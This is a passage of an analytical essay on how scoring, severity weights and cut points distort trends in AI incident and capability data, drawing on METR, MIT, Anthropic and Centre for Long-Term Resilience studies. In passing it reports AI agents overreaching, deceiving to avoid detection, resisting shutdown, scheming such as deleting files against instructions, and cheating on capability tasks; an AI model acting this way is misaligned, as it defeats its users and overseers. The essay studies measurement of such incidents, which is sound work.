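The middle level has moved from nearer the top (t = 0.67) to very near the bottom (t = 0.11), although no label or definition has changed. In the earlier example with 7, 7 and 15 incidents, this move would lower the p-value from 0.095 to 0.028. If the evaluator uses the logarithm of task length, t falls less, from 0.79 to 0.37. Scores based on measurements can therefore go out of date within a year.

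The number of incidents can also rise without any system changing level. Suppose the probability of an incident is 5 per cent plus one percentage point for every hour of task length, and each level has 1,000 deployments a year. In the first year, the evaluator would expect 55, 65 and 70 incidents at the three levels, from lowest to highest. In the second, the top level would have 150 and the other two would stay the same, so the total would rise from 190 to 270.

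Comparing the two years within each level would not control for capability, because the systems at the top level became more capable while their label stayed the same. Incidents at that level would still have more than doubled, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that safeguards had got worse or that users had become more reckless.

Some analysts score a category by its midpoint, but a category without an upper limit doesn't have one. Aktas and Wu (2015), in *Marginal Homogeneity Model for Ordered Categories with Open Ends*, warn that conclusions can change considerably with the scores when categories are open-ended. They propose rescaling midpoints by the median and the spread of the data. However, the rescaled scores in their worked example are still equally spaced, which treats the open-ended categories as if they were as wide as the others. The example gives z = 3.93 with conventional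 scores and 1.17 with their method. This difference is weak evidence about open ends, because their method multiplies each category's row score by its column score, which gives high values to both the lowest and the highest category.

A more direct solution is to measure the systems at the top level and average the results, but the best systems may exceed what the test can measure. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert reports that METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

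This uncertainty affects the slope much more than the p-value. In the example, t would be about 0.1 if the top level averaged 11 hours and close to zero if it averaged 270. For the counts of 7, 7 and 15, the p-value would be between 0.027 and 0.028 in both cases, but the estimated increase in incidents per hour of task length would be about 25 times as large with 11 hours as with 270.

### What grouping does to the slope

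Even when systems within a level differ greatly, an evaluator can sometimes recover the right slope from grouped data. Suppose that each extra unit of the dose raises the probability of an incident by b. The expected incident share at a level then depends only on the level's average dose. If the evaluator fits a straight line through the incident shares, as in the trend test,

expected slope = b × Cov(s, m) / Var(s)

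where

- s is the score of a deployment's level;
- m is the true average dose at that level;
- the covariance and variance run across all deployments.

If the scores are the true averages, s equals m and the expected slope is b. With other scores, the slope also depends on how far apart the levels are. The table shows the slopes for both years of the example, where b is one percentage point per hour.

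| Scores | Slope in year 1 | Slope in year 2 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages in each year | 1.00 | 1.00 | Percentage points per hour |
| 1, 2, 3 in both years | 0.75 | 4.75 | Percentage points per level |
| Year 1 averages in both years | 1.00 | 5.57 | Percentage points per hour |

With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the slope rises more than sixfold, which could make it look as if each level had become much more dangerous, even though an extra hour of task length has the same effect in both years. Using the outdated averages as scores is even more misleading, because the slope then has a meaningful unit but the wrong value.

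A level's average has to weight each model by its share of that level's deployments in the data. If one model accounts for most of the use, a simple mean over a list of models could be badly off.

Even with correct averages, grouping makes the estimated slope less precise. Suppose again that the top level's deployments are split evenly between systems with a horizon of 2 hours and systems with a horizon of 18 hours, while systems at each lower level are all alike. Task length has a variance of 39.5 across the three levels, and differences between the levels' averages account for 18.2 of it. A trend test using the averages would be 46 per cent as efficient (18.2/39.5) as one using each system's own task length, so the evaluator would need more than twice as many deployments to make up for the lost information.

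The slope is also correct only if the relationship is a straight line. If the probability of an incident rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, a level split evenly between 2-hour and 18-hour systems has the same incident rate as a level of 6-hour systems, because 6 is the geometric mean of 2 and 18. The evaluator should therefore score the level by averaging the logarithms of the systems' task lengths, since the logarithm of their ordinary average, 10 hours, would be too high.

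Differences between systems at the same level can also produce false positives when the evaluator counts several incidents per system. Suppose that there are ten systems at each level and that any system, whatever its level, is equally likely to average one incident a year or nine. The overall mean is five, and under a Poisson distribution the variance would also be five. The differences between systems add 16, for a total of 21. The Poisson version of the trend test would therefore use a standard deviation less than half the correct size and reject a true null hypothesis about 34 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. A permutation test avoids this if it shuffles whole systems among the levels and keeps each system's incidents together.

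### Levels that also change protection and detection

The calculations so far leave out the stronger safeguards and closer monitoring that often come with a higher level. Under ASL-3, Anthropic added classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs in real time, classifiers that review usage afterwards, a bug bounty programme, and partnerships for sharing information about threats. It also used more than 100 security controls to prevent and detect theft of the model. Blocking reduces the number of incidents, and monitoring increases the share that are recorded.

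The next table gives an invented example with two levels.

| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per 10,000 deployments | 100 | 200 |
| Share that safeguards block | 20% | 70% |
| Incidents that occur | 80 | 60 |
| Share of incidents detected | 30% | 80% |
| Incidents on record | 24 | 48 |

Recorded incidents double from the lower level to the higher one, but actual incidents fall by a quarter. An evaluator who used the record to argue that the higher level is less safe for the public would therefore be wrong. Harmful attempts also double, but the record matches that increase only because the effects of blocking and detection happen to cancel out.

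The size of the distortion depends on the type of incident. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 deployment measures specifically to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These measures could greatly affect the number of recorded attempts to get such help, but they would have little direct effect on how often a coding agent deletes the wrong files.

Comparisons between particular models can sometimes separate these effects. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had similar time horizons but different safeguards, so a difference in their incident rates might reflect protection and detection more than their ability to complete long tasks. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 had very different time horizons under the same ASL-3 standard, so comparing them is a better way to study capability, though still imperfect because Anthropic planned to keep refining its ASL-3 measures after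 launch.

### Definitions that change between versions

Redefining a level can also change which systems belong to it. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two and added another for weapons development. Two months later, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The three Opus models all came out between that change and the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, so revised definitions do not explain the sevenfold difference in their horizons.

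Rewording a threshold can matter even when the developer doesn't intend to move it. After the rewrite, readers pointed out that Anthropic's threshold for AI research could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. Before then, two analysts could have classified the same model differently without either misreading the policy.

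If a developer moves a boundary, the average at every affected level can rise even though the systems haven't changed. Suppose the middle level contains two systems with task lengths of 1 and 2 hours, and the top level contains two with 4 and 16 hours. If the developer raises the boundary so that the 4-hour system moves down to the middle level, the average task length rises from 1.5 to about 2.3 hours at the middle level and from 10 to 16 hours at the top level.

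| | Middle level, before | Middle level, after | Top level, before | Top level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task lengths, in hours | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 4, 16 | 16 |
| Average, in hours | 1.5 | 2.3 | 10 | 16 |
| Expected incident rate | 6.5% | 7.3% | 15% | 21% |

The incident rates follow the same formula as before, 5 per cent plus one percentage point per hour, and every system is assumed to have the same number of deployments. Both levels appear to have become more dangerous, although the four systems and their incidents have not changed. Medical statisticians call this effect stage migration. In cancer, for instance, better scans can lead doctors to reclassify some patients from an early to a late stage, and average survival then improves in both stages. An evaluator can avoid the effect by classifying all the systems under one version of the definitions.

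### METR's attempt to record differences within a level

A single level of harm, such as "serious", can also contain very different incidents. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which an AI agent acted against its user's intentions, METR tries to record such differences by scoring each incident on two axes, overreach and deceptiveness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope the user intended, and deceptiveness as the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence.

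On each axis, METR first places the incident in one of four tiers according to how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task, through getting round routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places the incident within its tier, based for overreach on how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same thing, and for deception on how hard it would have been to discover the behaviour reliably.

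This preserves information that four tiers alone would lose, and an analyst could use it to check whether incidents had become worse within a tier. But on the overreach axis the two stages measure different things. An agent might do something technically difficult that ordinary monitoring would catch easily. The incident would then score high within a low tier, but that would not mean it needed almost as much oversight to stop as incidents in the next tier.

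The grader, Claude Opus 4.7, may also be biased because some of the incidents involve it. Human graders or another developer's model could score a sample of the same incidents to check whether the positions agree. Even if they do, an analyst would still have to decide how far apart the tiers are before averaging scores across them.

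## Severity levels as the outcome: how weights change an incident trend

METR's tiers describe what happened in an incident, so an analyst would use them as an outcome, not a dose. To follow severity over time, the analyst adds up or averages the severity weights for each month or year. The choice of weights can change both the size and the direction of the trend.

### What sums and averages assume

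When severity levels 1, 2 and 3 are given weights of 1, 2 and 3 and summed, one incident at level 3 adds as much to the total as three incidents at level 1. If level 1 is a minor inconvenience and level 3 is a death, three inconveniences add as much as one death.

Averaging the weights requires fewer assumptions than summing them, because a change in the average depends only on the weights' spacing. With equal steps, one incident that moves from level 2 to level 3 cancels out another that moves from level 2 to level 1. A change in the sum also depends on where the weights start. Suppose one year has ten incidents, all at level 1, and the next has four, all at level 3. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the sum rises from 10 to 12. With weights of 11, 12 and 13, it falls from 110 to 52. The average rises by 2 in both cases because the spacing is the same. In Stevens's terms, an average needs an interval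 scale, while a sum needs a ratio scale.

The sum and the average also measure different things. If the number of incidents doubles and the mix of severity levels stays the same, the sum doubles but the average does not change. If a database starts to record more minor incidents, the sum rises and the average falls, even if the incidents that actually occur have not changed.

### A comparison that reverses

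In this invented example, an incident tracker records 100 incidents in each of two years.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average with weights 1, 2, 3 | Average with weights 1, 2, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| Year 2 | 55 | 25 | 20 | 1.65 | 3.05 |

Average severity falls slightly with the first set of weights and rises by more than a quarter with the second. The reason is easier to see if the average is written in terms of the gaps between weights:

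average = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)S₂ + (x₃ − x₂)S₃

where

- x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the weights of the three levels;
- S₂ is the share of incidents at level 2 or above;
- S₃ is the share of incidents at level 3.

Every incident contributes the lowest weight, every incident at level 2 or above adds the first gap, and every incident at level 3 also adds the second gap. Between the two years S₂ fell from 60 to 45 per cent and S₃ rose from 10 to 20 per cent, so the average changed by

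−0.15(x₂ − x₁) + 0.10(x₃ − x₂).

Average severity therefore rises if the second gap is more than 1.5 times the first. If the lower two weights are 1 and 2, the trend changes from falling to rising when the top weight passes 3.5 (t = 0.4).

The same formula shows that no increasing set of weights can give one year a lower average than the other if its share of incidents at or above every level is at least as large. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. The example fails it because year 2 has the smaller share at level 2 or above but the larger share at level 3. With 30, 50 and 20 incidents at the three levels, year 2 would have had shares of 70 and 20 per cent, both higher than in year 1, and the average would have risen under any increasing weights. For sums, the condition applies to numbers of incidents instead of shares, the total number must not fall, and the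 weights must be positive.

An analyst can check this condition before choosing any weights, but it concerns only the direction of the observed difference, which may be due to chance. In the example, the trend test gives z = −0.49 (p = 0.62) with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and z = 1.49 (p = 0.14) with weights of 1, 2 and 10. Neither result is significant, but Pearson's chi-squared test, which ignores the order of the levels, gives p = 0.0009, so the mix of incidents almost certainly changed. The share at the middle level fell while the shares at the lowest and highest levels rose, and these changes largely cancel out in an average.

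### Self-driving car incidents from 2014 to 2025

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain count with a severity-weighted trend, using 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. The incidents span 128 months, from July 2014 to February 2025. More than half of those months had no incidents, and no month had more than four.

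The severity weights were loosely based on KABCO, a scale for road crashes that runs from property damage to death.

| Severity level | Weight | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Abraham and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly number of incidents and another to the monthly sum of the weights. The count rose by 0.006 a month (p = 0.775) and the weighted sum by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078). They called the count flat and the weighted trend marginally significant, and suggested that incidents might be shifting towards higher impact although their frequency had stabilised.

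However, the two slopes are in different units. The average weight of the 75 incidents is 2.4, so if the mix of levels had stayed the same, a rise of 0.006 incidents a month would have increased the weighted sum by about 0.014 a month. The reported increase is only 0.011, so these figures are no evidence that the average incident became more severe.

The p-value of 0.775 for the count also looks wrong. A slope of 0.006 would be that far from significant only if the monthly counts varied around the line with a standard deviation of about nine incidents, which is impossible when no month had more than four. With the variance that the paper reports, 0.75, the p-value would be below 0.01. Elsewhere in the paper, a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, finds a significant rise in the monthly counts (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues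 say the two results are not directly comparable because one measures time in months and the other in standard deviations, but changing the unit of time does not change a p-value. The regression's estimate also works out at about the same slope, 0.006 incidents a month. The count probably did rise, so the contrast between a flat count and growing severity is doubtful.

The three incidents with a weight of 10 account for about 0.002 of the weighted slope of 0.011, and for only a little over a third of the difference between the two slopes. The rest of the difference comes from giving the 39 minor incidents a weight of 3 instead of 1. An incident's contribution to the slope is proportional to its weight multiplied by its distance in months from the middle of the period. Of the incidents with a weight of 10, one involved the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. It came 22.5 months before the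 middle and lowers the slope. The other two raise the slope. Allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software came 18.5 months after the middle, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 38.5 months after it. The severity analysis dates the Cruise incident to January 2023, although the paper elsewhere gives October 2023. With the later date, the three incidents would explain a little under half of the difference.

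Changing two of the 75 severity ratings would reverse the weighted trend. Abraham and colleagues point out that the database does not class the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 as severe. The ratings come from a field about national security impact, which seems to reflect regulatory or social consequences more than physical injury. Moving both crashes from minor to severe, which has a weight of 50, would change the weighted slope from +0.011 to about −0.005, because both happened in the first half of the period.

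Abraham and colleagues add that the ratings are subjective and that the weighted analysis can distinguish little when 96 per cent of incidents are in the two lowest levels. They recommend using validated severity scales in future reporting.

Better weights would not correct for what the media choose to cover. The database's monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of collisions that companies had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. When Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, press coverage raised the database's counts while the company's reported collisions fell to nearly zero. Since the database also tends to miss minor events, a change in coverage could change the average severity even if the collisions themselves did not change.

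### When raters disagree about severity

The fatal crashes show how much can depend on who rates an incident and what they think the scale measures. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot test of this for its tracker, which uses a large language model to rate reports from the AI Incident Database. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for the severity of ten types of harm, giving 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31, which by a common convention counts as only "fair". On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

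The formula is

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of levels and

- Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases that the first reviewer put at level i and the second at level j;
- Eᵢⱼ is the share one would expect if the two reviewers' ratings were unrelated.

The term (i − j)² spaces the levels equally, so a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 counts the same as one between levels 4 and 5. A two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Replacing i and j with other severity weights can change kappa even if the ratings stay the same.

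Suppose two reviewers rate 100 incidents on three levels. They agree on 55 incidents at level 1, 20 at level 2 and 5 at level 3. For ten incidents, one reviewer chooses level 1 and the other level 2. For the remaining ten, one chooses level 2 and the other level 3. In both groups, each reviewer gives the higher rating half the time. Kappa is 0.78 with weights of 1, 2 and 3, but 0.53 with weights of 1, 2 and 10, because disagreements about the top level count for far more. An analyst who plans to weight the top level heavily should calculate kappa with those weights, since equally spaced weights may overstate the ratings' reliability for that purpose.

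Rating errors make trends harder to detect. If the reviewers' errors were independent and equally large, a kappa of 0.31 would mean that single ratings were about 31 per cent as efficient as error-free ones, so an analyst would need roughly three times as many incidents to detect the same trend. This is only a rough guide, because the pilot was small and the kappa is pooled across ten types of harm. Some of the agreement may come from easy cases, such as both reviewers seeing that a deepfake caused no damage to infrastructure.

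Several language models matched or exceeded the human agreement figure of 0.31 for harm severity, but this does not establish that they can rate severity as well as an expert. The human figure is a low benchmark, and it compares one reviewer with the other, whereas MIT compared the models with the ratings both reviewers agreed on after discussing each incident. A consensus rating is likely to contain fewer errors than one person's first judgement, so it is easier to agree with.

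MIT also warns that language models can cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, although the pilot did not measure how much they do. If a model compressed true levels of 1, 3 and 5 into ratings of 2, 3 and 4, any change in the average would be half its true size, but the p-value would stay the same because the ratings would still be evenly spaced. If the model only lowered the highest ratings, it would hide changes among the worst incidents. Switching models partway through a series could also create a false trend. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model, which would avoid that problem.

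### Several harms in one incident

The MIT tracker rates each incident separately for each type of harm, so an analyst who wants one number per incident has to combine the ratings. Taking the highest rating ignores the others, and adding the ratings requires another set of weights to set, for instance, how much financial harm counts relative to physical injury.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* when they tested rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. The rules required a severity of at least 4 out of 5 in some category of harm. One of their ten test cases was about sexual deepfakes made without consent, and another was about psychological harm from chatbots. Both scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4 when assessed against the scale's written descriptions. The scale had no way to combine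 scores across categories, and its descriptions did not cover harms such as emotional dependence or loss of dignity.

The deepfake case also shows that the size of an incident depends partly on how it is defined. The AI system Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3, but that millions of them together reach 4 or 5. With weights of 1 to 5, a database that treated all the images as one incident would add at most 5 to its yearly total. If it counted each image separately, it would add millions, and no other event that year would visibly affect the trend. An analyst therefore needs a rule for what counts as one incident before the weights have a clear meaning.

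### Measures that use only the order of the levels

Some researchers try to avoid choosing weights. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, argue that people can often agree on which harms are worse without agreeing on how much worse, and propose a measure called AIH that takes only a ranking as its input. It is the area under a curve that plots the rank of each level, divided by the number of levels, against the cumulative share of cases. Working out the area gives

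AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / M

where M is the number of levels. An average rank is the same as an average with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on. AIH therefore assumes equal steps, even though its designers present it as independent of the distances between levels. In the two-year example it falls from 0.40 to 0.38, in the same direction as the average with weights of 1, 2 and 3.

AIH can change direction when someone adds a level that no incident falls into. If the tracker inserted an unused level between the middle and the top, the ranks of the levels in use would become 1, 2 and 4, and AIH would rise from 0.325 to 0.338. Analysts who use AIH don't have to argue about weights, but the scale's designers in effect chose the weights when they decided how many levels to have.

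Vei and colleagues tested AIH on 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. They ranked the groups of people affected, with artists at the bottom, workers in between and the general public at the top, so a case's score depended on who was harmed, not how badly. Political and economic harms had the highest AIH, 0.85, and financial and business harms the lowest, 0.51. When they swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, the order of the harm categories barely changed, which is good evidence that small disagreements about the ranking don't matter much in these data. Larger disagreements do matter, because the figure for political and economic harms could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on how the groups are ranked. None of these tests varied the spacing between ranks.

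Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, extend the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to several quantities at once. Their data are 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, which rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately. For each type of harm, they count the incidents at each of the five positive severity levels, then measure how unequal those counts are.

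The index ignores both the spacing between levels and their order. A type of harm with every incident at level 1 gets the same value as one with every incident at level 5, because all the incidents are at one level. In the two-year example, counts of 55, 25 and 20 would get the same value as 20, 25 and 55. A tracker that used the index could miss a shift from mostly minor to mostly severe incidents.

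Environmental harms have the highest value on one of the two main indices, 0.461, just below the maximum of 0.462 for data of this shape. Of the ten types of harm, they also have the lowest AIH for direct harm, because almost all the incidents have a direct environmental rating of 1. Malicious content has the lowest value on the index and the highest AIH. The index ranks the ten types in the opposite order from AIH for direct harm, except for one pair of neighbours. Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher value does not by itself mean greater severity, and advise using the indices together with AIH. They still suggest that environmental and infrastructure harms may deserve closer attention because of their high values. This is hard to justify, because the values mainly reflect how many incidents have the lowest rating.

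An analyst can also avoid a full set of weights by counting the incidents above a severity boundary, but then has to choose the boundary.

### The nuclear event scale

Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which has seven levels, from anomaly to major accident. It is designed so that each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. One event at level 7 would therefore count as much as about a million events at level 1, but only as much as seven if the levels were weighted 1 to 7.

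The intended spacing does not match the costs of real accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) compared INES levels with the damage from past nuclear events and found that costs rose by a factor of about 2.7 per level, rather than the intended ten. Weights based on that factor would make an event at level 7 equal to about 380 events at level 1. The costs of events at levels 3 and 4 did not differ significantly. This does not prove the tenfold steps wrong, because the study treats INES as mainly a measure of released radiation, and a large release in a remote area may cost less than a small one near a city. The IAEA also considers damage to radiation barriers and safety systems. Analysts therefore need to say which kind of severity they are measuring before they use a scale, even one with a stated spacing.

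Critics object particularly to the top level because it has no upper limit. The 2011 Fukushima accident cost about 35 times as much as the relationship between INES level and cost in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* predicts for level 7, and would fit that relationship only at level 10.6. Fukushima has the same INES level as Chernobyl. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) lists Three Mile Island, the American accident of 1979, at level 5, but *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reports that it ranks above Fukushima on the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, a continuous measure of released radiation that critics have proposed as an alternative.

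A continuous measure removes the upper limit, but it can leave the trend dependent on a single event. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* puts the expected cost of Fukushima at 170 billion dollars, 60 per cent of the total damage from all 184 events in its data. A trend in yearly costs would depend mostly on when that accident happened. With weights of 1 to 7, neither Fukushima nor any other catastrophe would affect the trend much. An analyst of AI incidents faces the same choice, with far less evidence about what the worst incidents would cost.

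## Trends in the share of cases above a cut point

A cut point is the boundary above which an analyst counts cases, as in "medium risk or higher". Reporting the share of cases above it implicitly scores the levels, because the share is the average when cases below the cut point score 0 and all others score 1. A case changes the share if it crosses the cut point, but not if it moves a long way on one side of it. The position of the cut point therefore matters in the same way as the spacing in a full set of scores.

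The invented incident tracker from the previous section recorded 40, 50 and 10 incidents at levels 1, 2 and 3 in one year, and 55, 25 and 20 in the next. The table shows the trend at each of the two possible cut points.

| Cut point | Year 1 | Year 2 | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above | 60% | 45% | −2.12 | 0.034 |
| Level 3 | 10% | 20% | 1.98 | 0.048 |

Two analysts who choose different cut points could report statistically significant trends in opposite directions from the same 200 incidents, and each would be right about the share of cases above their own cut point.

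### Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat profile of the person using the account, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. It divided the scores into four levels: low, medium, high and critical.

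Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues preferred addition to keep cases with a missing component. If someone uses Claude to write working malware but there is no known victim, a product would be zero, while a sum still includes the points for intent and for the model's help. The disadvantage is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Addition also treats a point from one component as equal to a point from another, so the number of points available for each component still acts as a weight and affects which accounts reach medium.

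The share of accounts at medium or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, z would be about 6.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

Changes in detection and selection are more plausible explanations for the rise. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better threat detection may have contributed. The score draws on Anthropic's own classifiers and threat intelligence, so an account could get a higher score simply because investigators saw more of what its user did. Guru and colleagues also included only 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned, choosing those with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. If investigators recorded more detail in one half of the year, the mix of accounts that qualified could have changed.

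As evidence that behaviour really changed, Guru and colleagues cite techniques that attackers use after breaking into a network. Searches for other accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2 per cent. These increases are much smaller than the 1.7-fold rise in the share at medium or higher, and the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves. The findings may still be consistent, because a moderate change in risk can move many accounts across a boundary if they were already close to it.

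### Converting a change in share into a shift

To estimate the size of the underlying change, suppose that risk follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in both halves of the year. If 33.5 per cent of accounts are above the cut point, their mean is 0.426 standard deviations below it. If 56.1 per cent are above it, the mean is 0.154 standard deviations above it. The mean has therefore moved by

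Φ⁻¹(0.561) − Φ⁻¹(0.335) = 0.154 + 0.426 = 0.58 standard deviations,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The next table applies the same shift to a higher and a lower cut point.

| Cut point | Share before | Share after | Change in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 14% | 9 | 2.9 |
| Medium or higher, as in Anthropic's data | 33.5% | 56.1% | 22.6 | 1.7 |
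| Low | 90% | 97% | 7 | 1.1 |

Percentage-point changes are largest when the cut point is near the middle of the distribution, and ratios are largest when few cases are above it. If the share above a high cut point nearly triples while the share above a middle one grows 1.7-fold, the worst cases have not necessarily worsened faster than the others. At a low cut point, a rise from 90 to 97 per cent does not mean that progress has slowed, since the share can't exceed 100 per cent. The share below that cut point falls from 10 to 3 per cent, a drop of more than two-thirds.

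It is better to convert the change in share at each cut point into a shift before comparing cut points. If the share above a high cut point had risen from 5 to 8 per cent, for example, the shift there would be only 0.24 standard deviations. A shift of 0.58 at another cut point would then show that the assumption of a fixed spread was wrong.

This check is not possible with a single cut point, so the figure of 0.58 depends on an untested assumption. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.58 standard deviations would be about 9 points. But if nearly a quarter of the accounts in the first half had scores no more than two points below the cut point, an increase of two points for every account would have produced the same rise in the share. Comparing the average or median score in each half would distinguish these possibilities.

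The share at medium or higher also provides little information about the most dangerous accounts. Guru and colleagues report that a majority of accounts in the second half were at medium, so at most about 6 per cent could have been at high or critical. The headline increase is therefore mainly evidence about the split between low and medium. Their report includes a chart of all four levels for each half, which is more useful for judging changes at high and critical.

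### A high cut point in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used a cut point to decide which cases counted as incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for public evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals, and of related behaviour, such as an agent deleting files after its user had told it not to.

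Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, and merged reports of the same event to get 698 incidents.

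The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold, from about 31,000 to 53,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use this comparison to argue that increased discussion alone does not explain the growth in incidents.

However, the difference between 4.9 and 1.7 partly reflects how rare incidents are. Their share of screened posts rose from 0.21 per cent in the first month to 0.60 per cent in the last, which is 2.9 times as high. Assuming a normal distribution, as before, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations. That is smaller than the 0.58 for Anthropic's accounts, although the ratio there was only 1.7. The normal distribution may poorly describe such an extreme tail, but under many distributions a small change in the average post would greatly increase the number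 above a very high cut point.

Part of the difference between a score of 4 and a score of 5 is whether the post provides clear evidence, such as a complete transcript. If users learned to post better screenshots, more incidents would score 5 even if AI agents misbehaved no more often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recognise that better evidence, wider use of agents and greater capability could explain a rise, and do not claim to have isolated a change in the models' tendency to scheme.

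Most of the incidents only just qualified.

| Minimum score | Incidents that qualify | Share of the 698 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report a trend only for incidents scoring 5 or higher. This is surprising, because their instructions to Claude state that scores of 7 to 9, aggregated over time, should reliably indicate trends. Only 30 incidents scored that high, but that might have been enough to detect a trend. If their number had grown in line with the rest, there would have been about 3 in the first month and 14 in the last, which gives a p-value of 0.013 in an exact test of equal rates.

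Shaffer Shane and colleagues used significance tests to compare daily incident counts in the first 32 days, which averaged 2 incidents a day, with those in the last 32 days, which averaged 10. The Mann–Whitney test compares every day in the first period with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in about 1,017 of the 1,024 pairs, counting ties as half, and p was about 5 × 10⁻¹². Welch's t-test, which compares the two averages, gave a similar result.

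They also fitted a Poisson regression to all 152 days and estimated growth of 47 per cent a month. After they controlled for the daily numbers of screened posts and negative posts about AI, the coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008 a day, which is growth of about 27 per cent a month. A negative binomial model still gave a significant trend, though the p-value was much larger, at 0.006.

Given these tests, the increase in the count at 5 or more is unlikely to be due to chance. But the tests all use the same cut point, so they cannot show whether better-documented or more serious incidents became more common at the same rate.

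Errors near the cut point could also change the count substantially. If Claude gave a 5 to one in every thousand of the 182,525 posts that deserved less, it would add about 183 posts, a fifth of the 895 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues kept. They compared Claude's scores with those of human experts on 52 posts and found substantial agreement (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.77), but that sample is too small to detect such a low error rate. If the error rate stayed constant, false incidents would have increased only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts, so they would have made the rise in genuine incidents look smaller than it was.

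### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Cut points can also make a gradual change in how people use AI look sudden. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a set of figures including the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development AI does. The index uses six levels developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that they run from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

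Anthropic reported that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the share was 1 per cent in March, so nearly all of the increase came in the five months to August.

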